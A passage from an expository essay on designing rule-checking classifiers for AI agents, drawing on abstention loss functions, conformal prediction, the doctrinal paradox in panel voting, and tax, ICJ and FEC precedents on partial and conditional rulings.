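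The Court objected that this separated the payment from the exchange it was part of. It instead treated Clark as if he had received all 425,000 NL shares and sold 125,000 back for the cash. On that view, his stake in NL fell from 1.3% to 0.92%, enough for the payment to count as capital gain, which was taxed more lightly at the time. A classifier that rules on single steps can therefore clear a step that is part of a forbidden whole, or forbid one that is acceptable in context.

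Courts also have to decide when a plan began. In the Federal Circuit's *GSS Holdings (Liberty) Inc. v. United States* (2023), a financing company made agreements in 2006 and 2007 that let it sell a troubled note to a bank and cover some of the bank's loss from an investor's account. In December 2011 a subsidiary of the bank took over the investor's position. The next day the financing company sold the note to the bank, which also received $24 million from the account. The IRS treated the sale and the payment as one sale between related parties, so the loss was not deductible.

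A lower court agreed after looking at what the parties intended in 2011. The Federal Circuit sent the case back because the end result test concerns intent from the outset, and the lower court had not determined when the outset was. The taxpayer argued that it was in 2006 and 2007, and the government argued that it was in 2011. An agent that describes only this week's steps to a classifier leaves out the information needed to determine when a series of steps began.

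Judges still disagree about whether to assess a plan as a whole or step by step. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* summarises an April 2026 decision about a four-step restructuring by the telecommunications group Liberty Global. The first three steps were meant to create about $4.8 billion of earnings in a subsidiary, so that the gain from selling it in the fourth step would count as a deductible dividend. The case concerned the economic substance doctrine, a separate rule that denies tax benefits to transactions unless they have both a real economic effect and a substantial non-tax purpose.

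Liberty Global argued that each of the first three steps was a basic business transaction to which the economic substance doctrine does not apply. Two of the three judges looked at the whole plan and denied the deduction. The dissenting judge would have asked whether the doctrine was relevant at each step, and would have allowed the deduction. The company also argued that it should keep part of the deduction even if the doctrine applied. The Tenth Circuit (2026) held that the company had waived this argument, partly because it had conceded that the first three steps lacked economic substance. In August the full court declined to rehear the case, with three judges dissenting (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*, 10th Cir. 2026).

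A body of rules for AI agents would need to adopt one of these tests, or it will be unclear which issues are separable. The binding commitment test is the easiest to apply from documents, but it would have treated the McDonald's merger and sale as separate even though the owners firmly intended to sell. The end result test covers such plans but requires evidence of intent. An agent's stored plan could supply some of that evidence if the classifier has access to the whole plan.

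### The cost of an error and the cost of a blank

After identifying the separable issues, the classifier has to select those it can classify reliably enough to rule on. Nguyen and Hüllermeier treat this as minimising an expected loss. For each label, the output is 0, 1 or ⊥, where ⊥ means abstention. In a conduct classifier, 0 would mean "forbidden" and 1 "permitted", so a plan with three issues would have 27 possible replies.

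The loss has two parts:

L = (number of wrong verdicts) + c × (number of abstentions)

The Hamming loss is the number of wrong verdicts. The expected loss is min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) for each issue ruled on, where pᵢ is the probability of "permitted", plus c for each issue left blank. Each issue adds to the total independently, so the classifier can minimise the total by choosing the smaller term for each issue. This yields the rule given earlier, to answer only when the risk of error is at most c. The classifier rules only when certain if c = 0, and always rules if c = 0.5, because the more probable verdict has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

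Suppose the purchasing agent has now found an order to hold the money, and c is 0.2. The remaining doubt on the third issue is whether the order covers this invoice.

| Issue | Probability of "permitted" | Risk of the better verdict | Cost of a blank | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.20 | Permitted |
| Press accusation | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | No verdict |
| Invoice, given the order | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Permitted |

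The partial ruling has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.33. Ruling on all three issues would have an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.58, and ruling on none would have an expected loss of 0.60. For this plan, the partial ruling has little more than half the expected loss of either alternative.

The reply contains two permissions, one blank and no prohibition. An agent that took this as encouragement and acted would break the rules about half the time. If the issues are independent, the probability that all three are permitted is 0.97 × 0.55 × 0.90, or 0.48. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.55.

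If the order appears to cover only future invoices, the third probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10. The classifier then rules "forbidden" on the invoice, with the same 0.10 risk of error, and the expected loss is again 0.33. The whole plan cannot be more likely to be permitted than its least likely part, so it is forbidden with probability at least 0.90. If the issues are independent, this holds whatever the answer on the press accusation. A favourable answer leaves the plan permitted with probability 0.97 × 0.10, or about 0.10, and an unfavourable one makes it certainly forbidden. (If the issues are related, a favourable answer could raise the third probability, but to no more than 0.10/0.55, or 0.18.) The classifier can therefore rule the plan "forbidden" overall while leaving the press accusation blank. The Hamming loss does not distinguish this reply from the earlier one, which left the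 plan open.

Treating both kinds of error equally is also a poor fit for conduct. If the classifier wrongly forbids a plan, the agent loses an opportunity, but if it wrongly permits one, someone may be harmed. The general version of Nguyen and Hüllermeier's method allows different penalties for the two mistakes, as long as the total is still the sum of the penalties on each issue. Suppose the penalty is 5 for a wrong "permitted" and 1 for a wrong "forbidden". In the original example, ruling "permitted" then has an expected penalty of 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 on the contract and 5 × 0.10 = 0.50 on the invoice. With c still at 0.2, the classifier would rule on the contract and leave the invoice blank.

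The penalty for a blank may also depend on how many there are. Nguyen and Hüllermeier consider a total penalty of a·m·c/(m + a) for a abstentions among m labels, so each further abstention adds less than the one before. With three issues and c = 0.2, the total is 0.15 for one blank, 0.24 for two and 0.30 for three. Ruling on the contract and the invoice now has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.28, while ruling on the contract alone has an expected loss of 0.03 + 0.24 = 0.27. The classifier drops its verdict on the invoice, although the expected loss from that verdict is still 0.10, because a second blank adds only 0.09. This penalty might suit an agent that must consult a lawyer if any issue is left open and can ask about several at once.

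Nguyen and Hüllermeier tested the approach on six standard data sets with between 6 and 174 labels, using a separate logistic regression for each label. They varied c from 0.05 to 0.5. Partial abstention often had a much lower loss than predicting every label or abstaining on all of them, and the share of blanks fell as c rose. The result is now mainly of historical interest. The classifiers were simple, and the experiments did not test whether a set of verdicts combined into a correct judgment about a plan.

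The F-measure is a common score that combines how many of a classifier's positive labels are right with how many of the actual positives it finds. Their theoretical analysis found that, under their generalised version, replacing a wrong label with a blank can lower the score. A developer who used such a score to select conduct classifiers could therefore favour one that gives wrong verdicts over one that leaves those labels blank.

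### When the whole set of answers has to be right

The rule of comparing each risk with c works because the loss is a sum over issues. It fails when a single wrong verdict spoils the whole reply, as when an agent will act on all the verdicts together. The loss is then 1 if any verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise. To minimise it, a classifier generally needs the probability of every complete set of verdicts (the joint distribution), not just the separate probabilities for each issue.

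An example in Park and Read (2022), in *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions*, shows how far apart the two approaches can be. Their example is abstract, but the numbers fit a question about who must withhold tax from a payment. Suppose the candidates are the buyer, the bank and the broker, and somebody must do it:

| Who must withhold | Probability |
|---|---|
| The broker only | 0.333 |
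| The bank only | 0.250 |
| The buyer only | 0.250 |
| The buyer and the bank | 0.167 |

The buyer has a duty to withhold with probability 0.42, the bank with probability 0.42 and the broker with probability 0.33. Each figure is below one half, so the best answer for each party taken separately is no. Together, these answers mean that nobody has to withhold, an outcome to which the classifier assigns zero probability. This is still the best complete reply by the Hamming measure, with 61% of its labels correct on average. The reply most likely to be entirely right is that only the broker has to withhold, which has a one in three chance of being correct.

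Abstention would prevent the error here if the penalty for a blank were low. The classifier would leave all three questions open with c = 0.2, but with c = 0.45 it would answer all three and be certain to make a mistake. The questions are not separable in the sense defined above, because if two answers are no, the third must be yes. Testing the combinations of answers would have revealed this.

Requiring the whole set to be right can lead a classifier to answer issues it would otherwise leave blank, even when the issues are independent. Suppose a plan has ten independent issues, the classifier has an 85% chance of being right on each, and each blank carries a penalty of 0.1. The issue-by-issue rule would leave all ten blank, because a risk of 0.15 exceeds 0.1, for a total penalty of 1.0. If the penalty is instead 1 for any number of errors, answering all ten has an expected penalty of 1 −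 0.85¹⁰, or 0.80. Answering everything now has the lowest expected penalty, even though the reply contains at least one error four times out of five, because once a reply probably contains an error, further errors add very little to the expected penalty. This doesn't happen if the penalty for a reply with errors is large compared with the total penalty for the blanks.

A safer design sets a limit in advance on the chance that a reply contains any wrong verdict, and drops uncertain verdicts to stay within it. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from past cases with known answers, can do this without a model of how the issues are related. For example, a designer could start with 99 past plans for which the right verdict on every issue is known. For each plan, the designer records the confidence of the classifier's most confident wrong verdict, or zero if it made no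 mistakes. The 90th smallest of these 99 figures becomes the threshold. On a new plan, the classifier gives only the verdicts whose confidence is above the threshold.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new plan is drawn from the same source as the old ones, its figure is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that its figure is no higher than the threshold, in which case every wrong verdict is dropped. With a threshold of 0.92, the classifier would keep its verdict on the supplier contract, at 0.97, and drop the other two.

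This guarantee limits the chance that a reply contains any error, though a classifier can meet it by dropping every verdict. The limit is an average over plans, so the classifier could do much worse on an unusual kind of plan. The guarantee no longer holds if agents begin to submit plans unlike those in the sample.

Dropping verdicts can also make the remaining ones misleading. In the version of the supplier case where the order covers only future invoices, the classifier is 90% confident that withholding the money is forbidden. This is below the required 0.92, so it would drop the warning and keep the permission on the contract. Every remaining verdict would probably be right, even though the plan would almost certainly be forbidden. To avoid this, the classifier could check the overall verdict before it drops anything, and mark each omitted issue as open so that the agent does not assume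 it is permitted. It would also need calibration cases that record when steps were linked. Otherwise "the liquidation causes no tax" would count as a correct verdict for the Millers' company.

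## When a panel votes issue by issue

A panel's combined verdicts can contradict each other even when every member is consistent. A single classifier can check its verdicts against each other before it replies, but a panel has to combine its members' verdicts first. A conduct classifier may well be a panel, since many legal rulings come from several judges and automated judging often relies on a vote among several models.

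### The doctrinal paradox

Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, objected that theories of how appeal courts decide cases ignored that these courts decide as groups. The best-known example of the difficulty of deciding as a group comes from their *The One and the Many* (1993). Three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract.

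| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Judge C thinks that no valid contract existed, but that the conduct would have breached one. Two of the three judges find a contract and two find a breach, yet only Judge A finds the defendant liable. The defendant therefore loses if the court votes on each issue and derives the result from those votes, but wins if it votes directly on liability. This conflict, called the doctrinal paradox, arises because the two majorities have only Judge A in common.

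Voting issue by issue can even produce a conclusion that no member of the panel supports. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. If each employee rejects a different point, every point has a two-thirds majority, but all three employees oppose the plan.

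### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They assume that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (the member never accepts both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the rest). They then set three conditions for a rule that turns the members' judgments into a group judgment:

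- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such members.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if members swap their judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

Suppose a group of two or more has to judge two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. The theorem states that no rule can meet all three conditions and always produce group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

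The contract case shows the core of the proof. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges support it. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "it is false that there was both" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, completeness requires it to hold that there was both a contract and a breach, although it has rejected each.

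A panel can also reach an inconsistent result when its members give numerical estimates instead of votes. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which experts estimate related economic quantities. Each expert's estimates satisfy an agreed constraint, but the medians and averages of those estimates violate it.

### Voting on issues or on the outcome

The main argument for voting on issues is that the result then follows from the reasons. A court that finds a valid contract and a breach, and then dismisses the claim, gives later parties nothing they can apply. Voting on the outcome can also produce a majority of judges who disagree about the reasons for it. Judges B and C both reject liability, but each accepts the point that the other denies, and neither issue has a majority against it.

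The case for voting on the outcome is that most of the panel then believes the decision is right. Issue voting would impose the pay cut that all three employees oppose. Its result also depends on how the question is divided. If the court merges its two issues into one, "did the defendant break a valid contract?", the majority answer changes from yes to no. List and Pettit point out that nothing about the propositions themselves makes some of them premises and others conclusions. In defense of issue voting, legal doctrine often fixes the division, as it does in contract law, but a new body of rules for AI agents may not.

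The two methods also make different mistakes. Suppose a plan needs favourable answers on two issues, and each of three judges is right 80% of the time on each issue, independently of everything else.

| Correct answers | Chance that issue voting permits the plan | Chance that outcome voting permits the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 80% | 70% |
| One favourable | 9% | 7% |
| Neither favourable | 1% | 0.5% |

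When a plan needs every issue to be favourable, issue voting approves every plan that outcome voting would, because a majority that accepts all the issues is also a majority on each. It can also approve plans that outcome voting would reject, so it approves more of the acceptable plans but also more of the forbidden ones. When one favourable ground is enough, outcome voting approves every plan that issue voting would.

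Kornhauser and Sager did not think that either issue voting or outcome voting was always better. They proposed a "metavote", in which the judges first discuss and vote on which method to use for that case. The judges would consider factors such as whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more, whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. For a conduct classifier, the risk of serious harm from wrongly permitting a plan would favour outcome voting when permission requires a favourable finding on every issue.

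### Publishing only some of the verdicts

Issue voting makes partial rulings easy, since each published verdict has its own majority. But a requester who combines the verdicts can reach a conclusion that most of the panel rejects. If the court announces in January that the contract is valid and in June that the conduct was a breach, the claimant will conclude that the defendant is liable, which two of the three judges deny. The court has then in effect adopted issue voting for the whole case without deciding to.

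By contrast, a panel that votes only on outcomes has no verdicts on issues to publish when it can't agree on the whole plan. If it publishes a view on one issue, the requester can't tell how much closer this brings the plan to approval. In either case, the panel can help by also reporting how many members would accept the whole plan.

A higher threshold prevents the contradiction. List and Pettit report a theorem for a panel that votes on k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one. If the panel accepts only what more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, its verdicts are always consistent. Fewer than 1/k of the members then oppose any one accepted verdict, so even with k verdicts, the members who oppose at least one cannot make up the whole panel. At least one member therefore accepts every verdict, and because that member's views are consistent, the verdicts are too.

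The contract case has three propositions, so the threshold is more than two-thirds. A panel of three judges would have to be unanimous, and a panel of nine would need seven votes. With nine judges, each issue could pass with seven votes while only five judges accept both, so the panel would publish its rulings on the two issues and give no verdict on liability. If it derives liability from them anyway, that conclusion has fewer votes than the rule requires.

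The drawback is that many questions stay open. List and Pettit warn that most groups could not get anything done this way. A classifier that can give partial rulings can work this way more easily, because it can rule on some issues and leave others undecided.

A panel that wants a yes or no on every issue can instead make a yes harder to reach than a no. *Classification aggregation* (2026) restates the paradox for a conclusion that needs two favourable answers. If a rule combines votes separately on each question and follows a unanimous panel, it can be consistent only if it requires a yes from every member of some fixed group. If that group is the whole panel, a single objection makes the verdict "forbidden". Treating yes and no differently in this way breaks List and Pettit's systematicity condition, but it may suit decisions about whether to permit something dangerous.

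### The International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons

In the 1990s the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. On 8 July 1996 the fourteen judges replied in six paragraphs, with a separate vote on each. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out the result:

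| Paragraph | Finding | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| A | No rule specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| B | No rule comprehensively and universally prohibits it | 11–3 |
| C | It is unlawful if it breaks the UN Charter's rules on force | Unanimous |
| D | It must comply with the law of armed conflict | Unanimous |
| E | It would generally break that law, but the ICJ reaches no conclusion on extreme self-defence | 7–7, with the president's casting vote in favour |
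| F | States must negotiate nuclear disarmament and conclude those negotiations | Unanimous |

Paragraph E leaves open the case in which a state's survival is at stake. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), the judges could not "conclude definitively" whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons would then be lawful, given the state of the law and the facts they had. The General Assembly therefore received a general rule and a duty to disarm, but no answer on the situation nuclear states care about most.

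The ICJ put the general rule and the open exception in paragraph E to a single vote. Judges Shahabuddeen, Weeramantry and Koroma voted against it, but they had also voted against paragraph B, the finding that no comprehensive ban exists, so their votes on E did not mean they considered nuclear weapons lawful. If the ICJ had split paragraph E, the general rule might have had a clear majority, and readers could have seen how many judges thought the exception undecidable.

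Judge Higgins, who also voted against paragraph E, said the refusal to decide was unnecessary and wrong in law. Campaigners overstated the opinion. Reaching Critical Will's *International Court of Justice and its 1996 advisory opinion* begins by calling it a ruling that nuclear weapons are "generally illegal", although the ICJ ruled on their threat or use and left a major exception open.

### The US Federal Election Commission

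The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law, has six seats divided between the parties and needs four votes to issue an advisory opinion. When a request contains several questions, the FEC can answer those that get four votes and report that it could not approve an answer to the rest. Unlike the ICJ, where half the judges and the president voted for the statement that the question was undecidable, the FEC may leave a question open even when every commissioner is certain of the answer.

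In October 2024 the FEC considered a request from the Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee and Senator Jacky Rosen's campaign to share the cost of "hybrid" television ads, which promote both a named candidate and the party's candidates in general. According to Holtzman Vogel's *In Compliance* (2024), the commissioners first split 3–3 on two rival drafts, then approved a shorter one 5–0, with one abstention.

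According to the FEC (2024), the opinion let the two committees split the cost evenly if Rosen got no more time and space than the generic candidates. Any part of an ad in which she appeared or spoke counted as promotion of her. The approved text, the FEC's *AO 2024-14 Draft D* (2024), gave no answer on two of the three sample ads. One of these raised the question of whether references to Donald Trump could count as promotion of the party. The Republican commissioners supported an FEC draft under which they could, and the Democrats supported one under which they could not.

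This gap limited what the committees could do with the answer. If half of an ad promotes Rosen and the other half attacks Trump, splitting the cost evenly is safe only if the attack counts as party promotion. Still, Holtzman Vogel notes that both parties had run hybrid ads for 20 years even though a majority of commissioners had never agreed that they were allowed.

Lawyers and watchdogs disagree about what it means when the FEC leaves a question open. Holtzman Vogel, which had filed comments for the Republican side, wrote that the split preserved the status quo. Covington's *The FEC Where a Tie Can Be Almost a Win* (2014) had gone further, advising all but the most cautious requesters to go ahead after a 3–3 tie, because enforcement also takes four votes. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center, in *FEC Deadlocks On Attempted Evasion of Disclosure Laws*, criticised the FEC for failing to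 agree on five of eight ads in a 2012 request that the group saw as an attempt to avoid revealing donors.

However, a tie gives the requester no legal protection. In *Ready for Ron v. Federal Election Commission* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that only a favourable opinion protects the requester from penalties. After a tie, the FEC can start a case if a single commissioner changes sides.

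That lawsuit followed another partial answer. Ready for Ron, a committee that wanted Florida's governor Ron DeSantis to run for president, planned to give him its supporters' contact details. The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2022-12* (2022) said the committee could not do so if he was a candidate or was "testing the waters" for a campaign, because the list was worth more than the $2,900 contribution limit. The commissioners could not agree on whether the committee could give him the list if he was neither a candidate nor testing the waters.

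The court held that the distinction made no difference. Accepting such a valuable list would make DeSantis a candidate or mean that he had begun testing the waters, so the same limit would apply. The question the FEC had left open could not be separated from the two it had answered, and a committee that took the lack of an answer as permission would have broken the law.

A panel can also agree on an answer without agreeing on the reasons. In the FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2025-04* (2025), the commissioners agreed that a research group's books, broadcasts and other output qualified for a media exemption, but two drafts with different reasons each failed 2–2. The group got a complete answer for the activities it had described, but little to help it predict the answer for a new one.

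The four-vote rule does not prevent the doctrinal paradox. Suppose two commissioners accept both of the points a plan needs, two accept only the first and two accept only the second. Each point gets four votes, but four commissioners also conclude that the plan fails. List and Pettit's threshold would require five votes.

The FEC has had too few members to issue opinions since May 2025. It had two in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that a Senate committee advanced two nominees on 1 December. If the Senate confirms both and nobody leaves, the FEC will have exactly four members, and every answer will have to be unanimous.

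### Three models and the supplier

Suppose three models rule on the supplier case after the purchasing agent has found an order to hold the money. The open question is whether the order covers the invoice.

| | Contract | Press accusation | Invoice | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Model B | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
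| Model C | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Majority | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

If the panel publishes only the majority ruling on each issue, the agent receives three permissions and carries out a plan that two of the three models would forbid. If it publishes only the majority ruling on the plan as a whole, the agent is told that the plan is forbidden but not what to change.

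The panel could publish the contract and invoice verdicts and leave the press accusation open. These two verdicts cannot conflict, because the models disagree about only one of them, the invoice, and the paradox arises only when at least two issues are divided. But if the agent later asks about the press accusation alone and gets a favourable majority, the agent will again have three permissions.

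When the panel votes on three issues and the whole plan, List and Pettit's threshold is more than three-quarters, so three models must be unanimous. Under that rule, the panel would permit the contract step and leave the rest open. Even a unanimous vote may be weak evidence if the models share training or context, since *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a panel may contain far fewer independent judgments than members.

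The most useful reply would show how each model voted and give the totals: three to none on the contract, two to one on each of the other issues, and one to two on the whole plan. The agent could then see that Model B objects only to withholding payment on the invoice. If the agent pays the invoice and only stops ordering, Models A and B both permit the new plan, and the majority on the issues agrees with the majority on the outcome.

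## Rulings that hold only on stated assumptions

A classifier that lacks a fact can often still work out what follows from each possible answer. It can then issue a conditional ruling, which gives the agent a verdict and the assumptions it depends on. In the supplier case, the retailer may withhold the invoice money if the tax authority has ordered it to, and otherwise must pay.

A ruling worded with "if" gives the result only when the assumption holds. "The retailer may withhold the invoice if an order exists" leaves open what happens without an order. Most readers would conclude that the retailer must then pay, which is right here but would be wrong if the contract also allowed the retailer to withhold payment for damaged goods. If a classifier has the result for both cases, it should state both.

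### Three kinds of condition

Conditions differ in who can find out whether they are true, and when:

| Kind of condition | Example from the supplier case | Who can resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the requester could supply | The retailer has received an order to hold the money | The purchasing agent, by searching the records |
| A future event | The supplier pays its tax debt before the invoice falls due | Nobody yet |
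| An unsettled question of rule | A press report is an acceptable ground for dropping a supplier | The institution that keeps the community's norms |

If the agent could supply the fact, the classifier can ask for it or rule on both possibilities. Asking gives a simpler answer, but ruling on both avoids a second request.

Some future events are within the requester's control and others are not. The retailer can only wait and check whether the supplier pays its tax debt, but it decides for itself whether to release the invoice money as soon as an order ends. A condition about the requester's later conduct works as an undertaking, because the agent can make it true by keeping to it.

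An unsettled rule is the hardest thing to turn into a condition. An agent given the ruling "Permitted if the community accepts press reports as a ground" has nothing to look up, but does learn that this norm is the only remaining obstacle and which body to ask. The IRS handles some legal questions of this kind by having the taxpayer commit to a view in a representation.

### Missing facts and future events in Australian law

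Australian law treats missing facts and future events differently, and a dispute about a family's cattle stations forced the courts to say where one ends and the other begins. An Australian taxpayer can ask the Commissioner of Taxation for a private ruling, which binds the tax office if the taxpayer relies on it. The Commissioner must normally make the ruling, even if the answer is unfavourable. Two sections of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 deal with gaps in the request:

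- Under section 357-105, if the Commissioner considers that he needs further information to make the ruling, he must ask the applicant for it. He may decline only if the applicant does not provide it within a reasonable time.
- Under section 357-110, if he considers that the correctness of the ruling would depend on which assumptions he made about "a future event or other matter", he may decline, or he may make the assumptions he thinks most appropriate and rule.

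How a gap is classified therefore decides whether the applicant has a right to be asked about it. It also affects the right to appeal, because a taxpayer can object to an adverse ruling and then go to a tribunal or court, but has nothing to challenge if no ruling is made.

*Commissioner of Taxation v Hacon Pty Ltd* (2017), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned the family of Walter Hacon, a grazier who died in 2012. A family trust ran the grazing business on twelve properties. In good years the trust passed its profits to a company, Hacon Pty Ltd, which invested them outside farming and paid for feed, water and new equipment in bad years. The company had built up net assets of about A$30 million.

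Hacon's three sons wanted to divide the business. Each already managed his own properties, some of them 600 km from the others, and joint decisions were difficult. They also wanted to protect the company's assets from claims against any one of them. Under their plan, the company would pay its retained profits as dividends to new trusts, which would pass the money to three new companies, one for each son's family.

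On 20 May 2016 they asked the Commissioner whether Australia's general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the tax office cancel tax benefits, would apply to the plan. In July he replied that he was inclined to decline. He mentioned several gaps in the description but added that his letter was not a request for information. The family's lawyers sent further details anyway and offered to supply anything else he needed. On 17 August he declined to rule, and named seven matters that he said would require assumptions about the future even if the family gave him information on them:

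1. How the family trust would repay A$20.8 million that it proposed to borrow.
2. Whether the new companies would actually receive the income that one group of trusts assigned to them, and how.
3. The same question for a second group of trusts.
4. Whether the new companies would receive a one-third interest in the proposed loan.
5. How the families would divide the trust's assets and debts after the liquidation of Hacon Pty Ltd.
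6. What would happen to the land that two other family companies owned.
7. What each trust and new company would own and owe immediately after the restructure.

The family initially won in the Federal Court of Australia, in *Hacon v Commissioner of Taxation* (2017). Justice Logan read the two letters as evidence that the Commissioner thought he needed more information. The Commissioner had written, for example, that the family had not identified the whole of the circumstances. On that reading, the law obliged him to ask for the information, which he had expressly refrained from doing. The judge accepted that the Commissioner might still be unable to rule after asking, and that the law would then allow him to decline. But Justice Logan called the grounds for declining "safe havens after a long voyage, not ports of first call". He set the refusal aside and sent the request back.

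Five months later, three judges reversed this decision. In their view, the Commissioner had listed the seven matters as reasons for not ruling and had never said he needed them to rule. They also held that a gap can be both information and an assumption. How a loan will be repaid, for example, is information about the plan and an assumption about the future. The Commissioner has a duty to ask for information only if he cannot rule without it and could rule with it. Nothing showed that the seven matters met this test, individually or together.

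The family had relied on an earlier case, *CTC Resources* (1994), in which the Commissioner assumed a detail of a financing transaction that the applicant could have supplied. Justice Gummow held that the Commissioner should not make assumptions about information that the applicant might have the opportunity to provide. He gave the example of a trust whose future beneficiaries are not yet known. The Commissioner may assume that they will be Australian residents and rule on that basis, because nobody can know whether they will be. The appeal judges in *Hacon* did not overturn this principle, but held that it does not require the Commissioner to request everything an applicant could describe.

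A weakness of the appeal decision is that it let the Commissioner decline to rule even though most of the seven matters were the family's own future choices. The sons could have stated how they would divide the land, and a ruling could have held them to it. The Commissioner had the power to rule on such assumptions, but the law left the choice to him, and the judges did not have to decide whether he had chosen well. The duty to ask also depends on what the Commissioner considers necessary, so an official who would rather not rule can avoid it by concluding that no answer from the applicant would be enough. The judges did warn that the Commissioner may not deny an applicant a ruling just by labelling a missing detail an assumption.

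The Commissioner, however, had good reason to hesitate. The anti-avoidance rule takes into account how a scheme was carried out as well as how it was planned, and an earlier court had found it hard to see how anyone could apply the rule in advance. The seven open matters also allowed 128 combinations of answers, even with only two possible answers each.

Justice Logan's order of steps is the better default for a conduct classifier, because asking an agent a question takes seconds, while a letter from the Commissioner can extend a 60-day target. Under the appeal judges' test, the classifier would stop asking when no answer the agent could give now would settle the verdict.

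### Current practice of the Australian tax office

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) can still decline to rule when the ruling would depend on certain assumptions. Its *When we would not give a private ruling*, updated in August 2025, lists this ground, along with requests about arrangements that the taxpayer is not seriously contemplating. It does not list doubt about what the law means as a separate ground, whereas the American no-rule list removes whole questions of law and fact from the program.

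Applicants can propose assumptions themselves. According to the ATO's *Private rulings*, an applicant may need to include an assumption, and the reason for it, when an issue requires a fact that is impossible to verify with reasonable certainty. For rulings on the anti-avoidance rule, the ATO makes assumptions only in limited instances and must be comfortable that they are appropriate and can be "reliably made". It does not rule on hypothetical situations, but it can rule on a future plan if the facts are reasonably certain.

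If the taxpayer then does something substantially different from what the request described, the ruling does not apply. Justice Logan likewise said in the first *Hacon* decision that the facts in a ruling may be hypothetical and that the applicant bears the risk that reality departs from them. The office has to state clearly which future facts it assumed, but it does not have to predict them correctly.

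The law is less strict about where the assumptions are stated. Before ruling, the Commissioner must tell the applicant which assumptions he proposes to make and allow a reasonable opportunity to respond. But the section on the contents of a private ruling only requires it to identify the person, the scheme and the legal provision. A note to that section refers back to the duty to tell the applicant about assumptions. This works when one taxpayer receives both the correspondence and the ruling. But software agents may pass a ruling on to other agents that never saw the correspondence, so a conduct classifier should write every assumption into the ruling itself.

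The opportunity to respond is also worth copying, because one exchange before the ruling can replace a wrong assumption with a fact. For example, if the classifier proposes to assume that the supplier still owes tax, the purchasing agent may be able to report that the supplier settled its debt last week.

### What makes a condition useful

A conditional ruling can be true and still be worthless. "The retailer may withhold the invoice if withholding is lawful" is true whatever the facts and the law are. It applies only where withholding is lawful, and there the retailer may withhold by definition. It rules out no possibility, so the agent learns nothing from it.

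The ruling "The retailer may withhold the invoice if the tax authority has ordered it to hold the money" could be wrong, because the law might require payment even if such an order exists. The classifier has therefore taken a position on the rule, and the agent can use it. One can test any proposed condition by trying to describe a situation in which the condition is true and the verdict is false. If no such situation is conceivable, the condition only repeats the question.

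Disguised versions are more common than the plain one. "Permitted provided that no other rule prohibits it" leaves most of the agent's question unanswered. So does "permitted assuming compliance with all contractual obligations", when the agent has asked about the contract. In the Hacon case, a ruling on the assumption that the restructure was not a tax avoidance scheme would have done the same. A condition that repeats only one of several issues is less of a problem. "The plan is permitted if a press report is an acceptable ground" leaves the second issue unresolved, but the agent learns that the classifier has settled the other two.

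A useful condition is also one the agent can check before it acts. The agent can search the retailer's records for an order, but it can't check whether a court will eventually convict the supplier, and the invoice will be long overdue by the time of a conviction. Sometimes a classifier can replace a condition that the agent can't check with one that is easier to observe. For example, if the retailer can't see tax records, the classifier could replace "the supplier still owes tax" with "the tax authority has not told the retailer that the order has ended", provided the rules allow the retailer to rely on notice.

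Finally, the condition must be likely enough to matter. "The retailer may withhold the invoice if the supplier cancels the debt" is checkable and does not repeat the question, but suppliers rarely cancel debts. Likelihood matters most when the classifier can rule on only one side of the condition, because a ruling that covers both sides helps every time. The classifier earlier estimated a 20% chance that an order exists, so a ruling that covers only that case would help one time in five.

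Each added assumption also makes a ruling less likely to apply, which limits how many it can usefully rest on. If a ruling rests on seven independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all seven hold is only 48% (0.9⁷). To raise that chance to 90%, each assumption would have to be about 98.5% likely. This is a good reason for the ATO to insist on reasonably certain facts.

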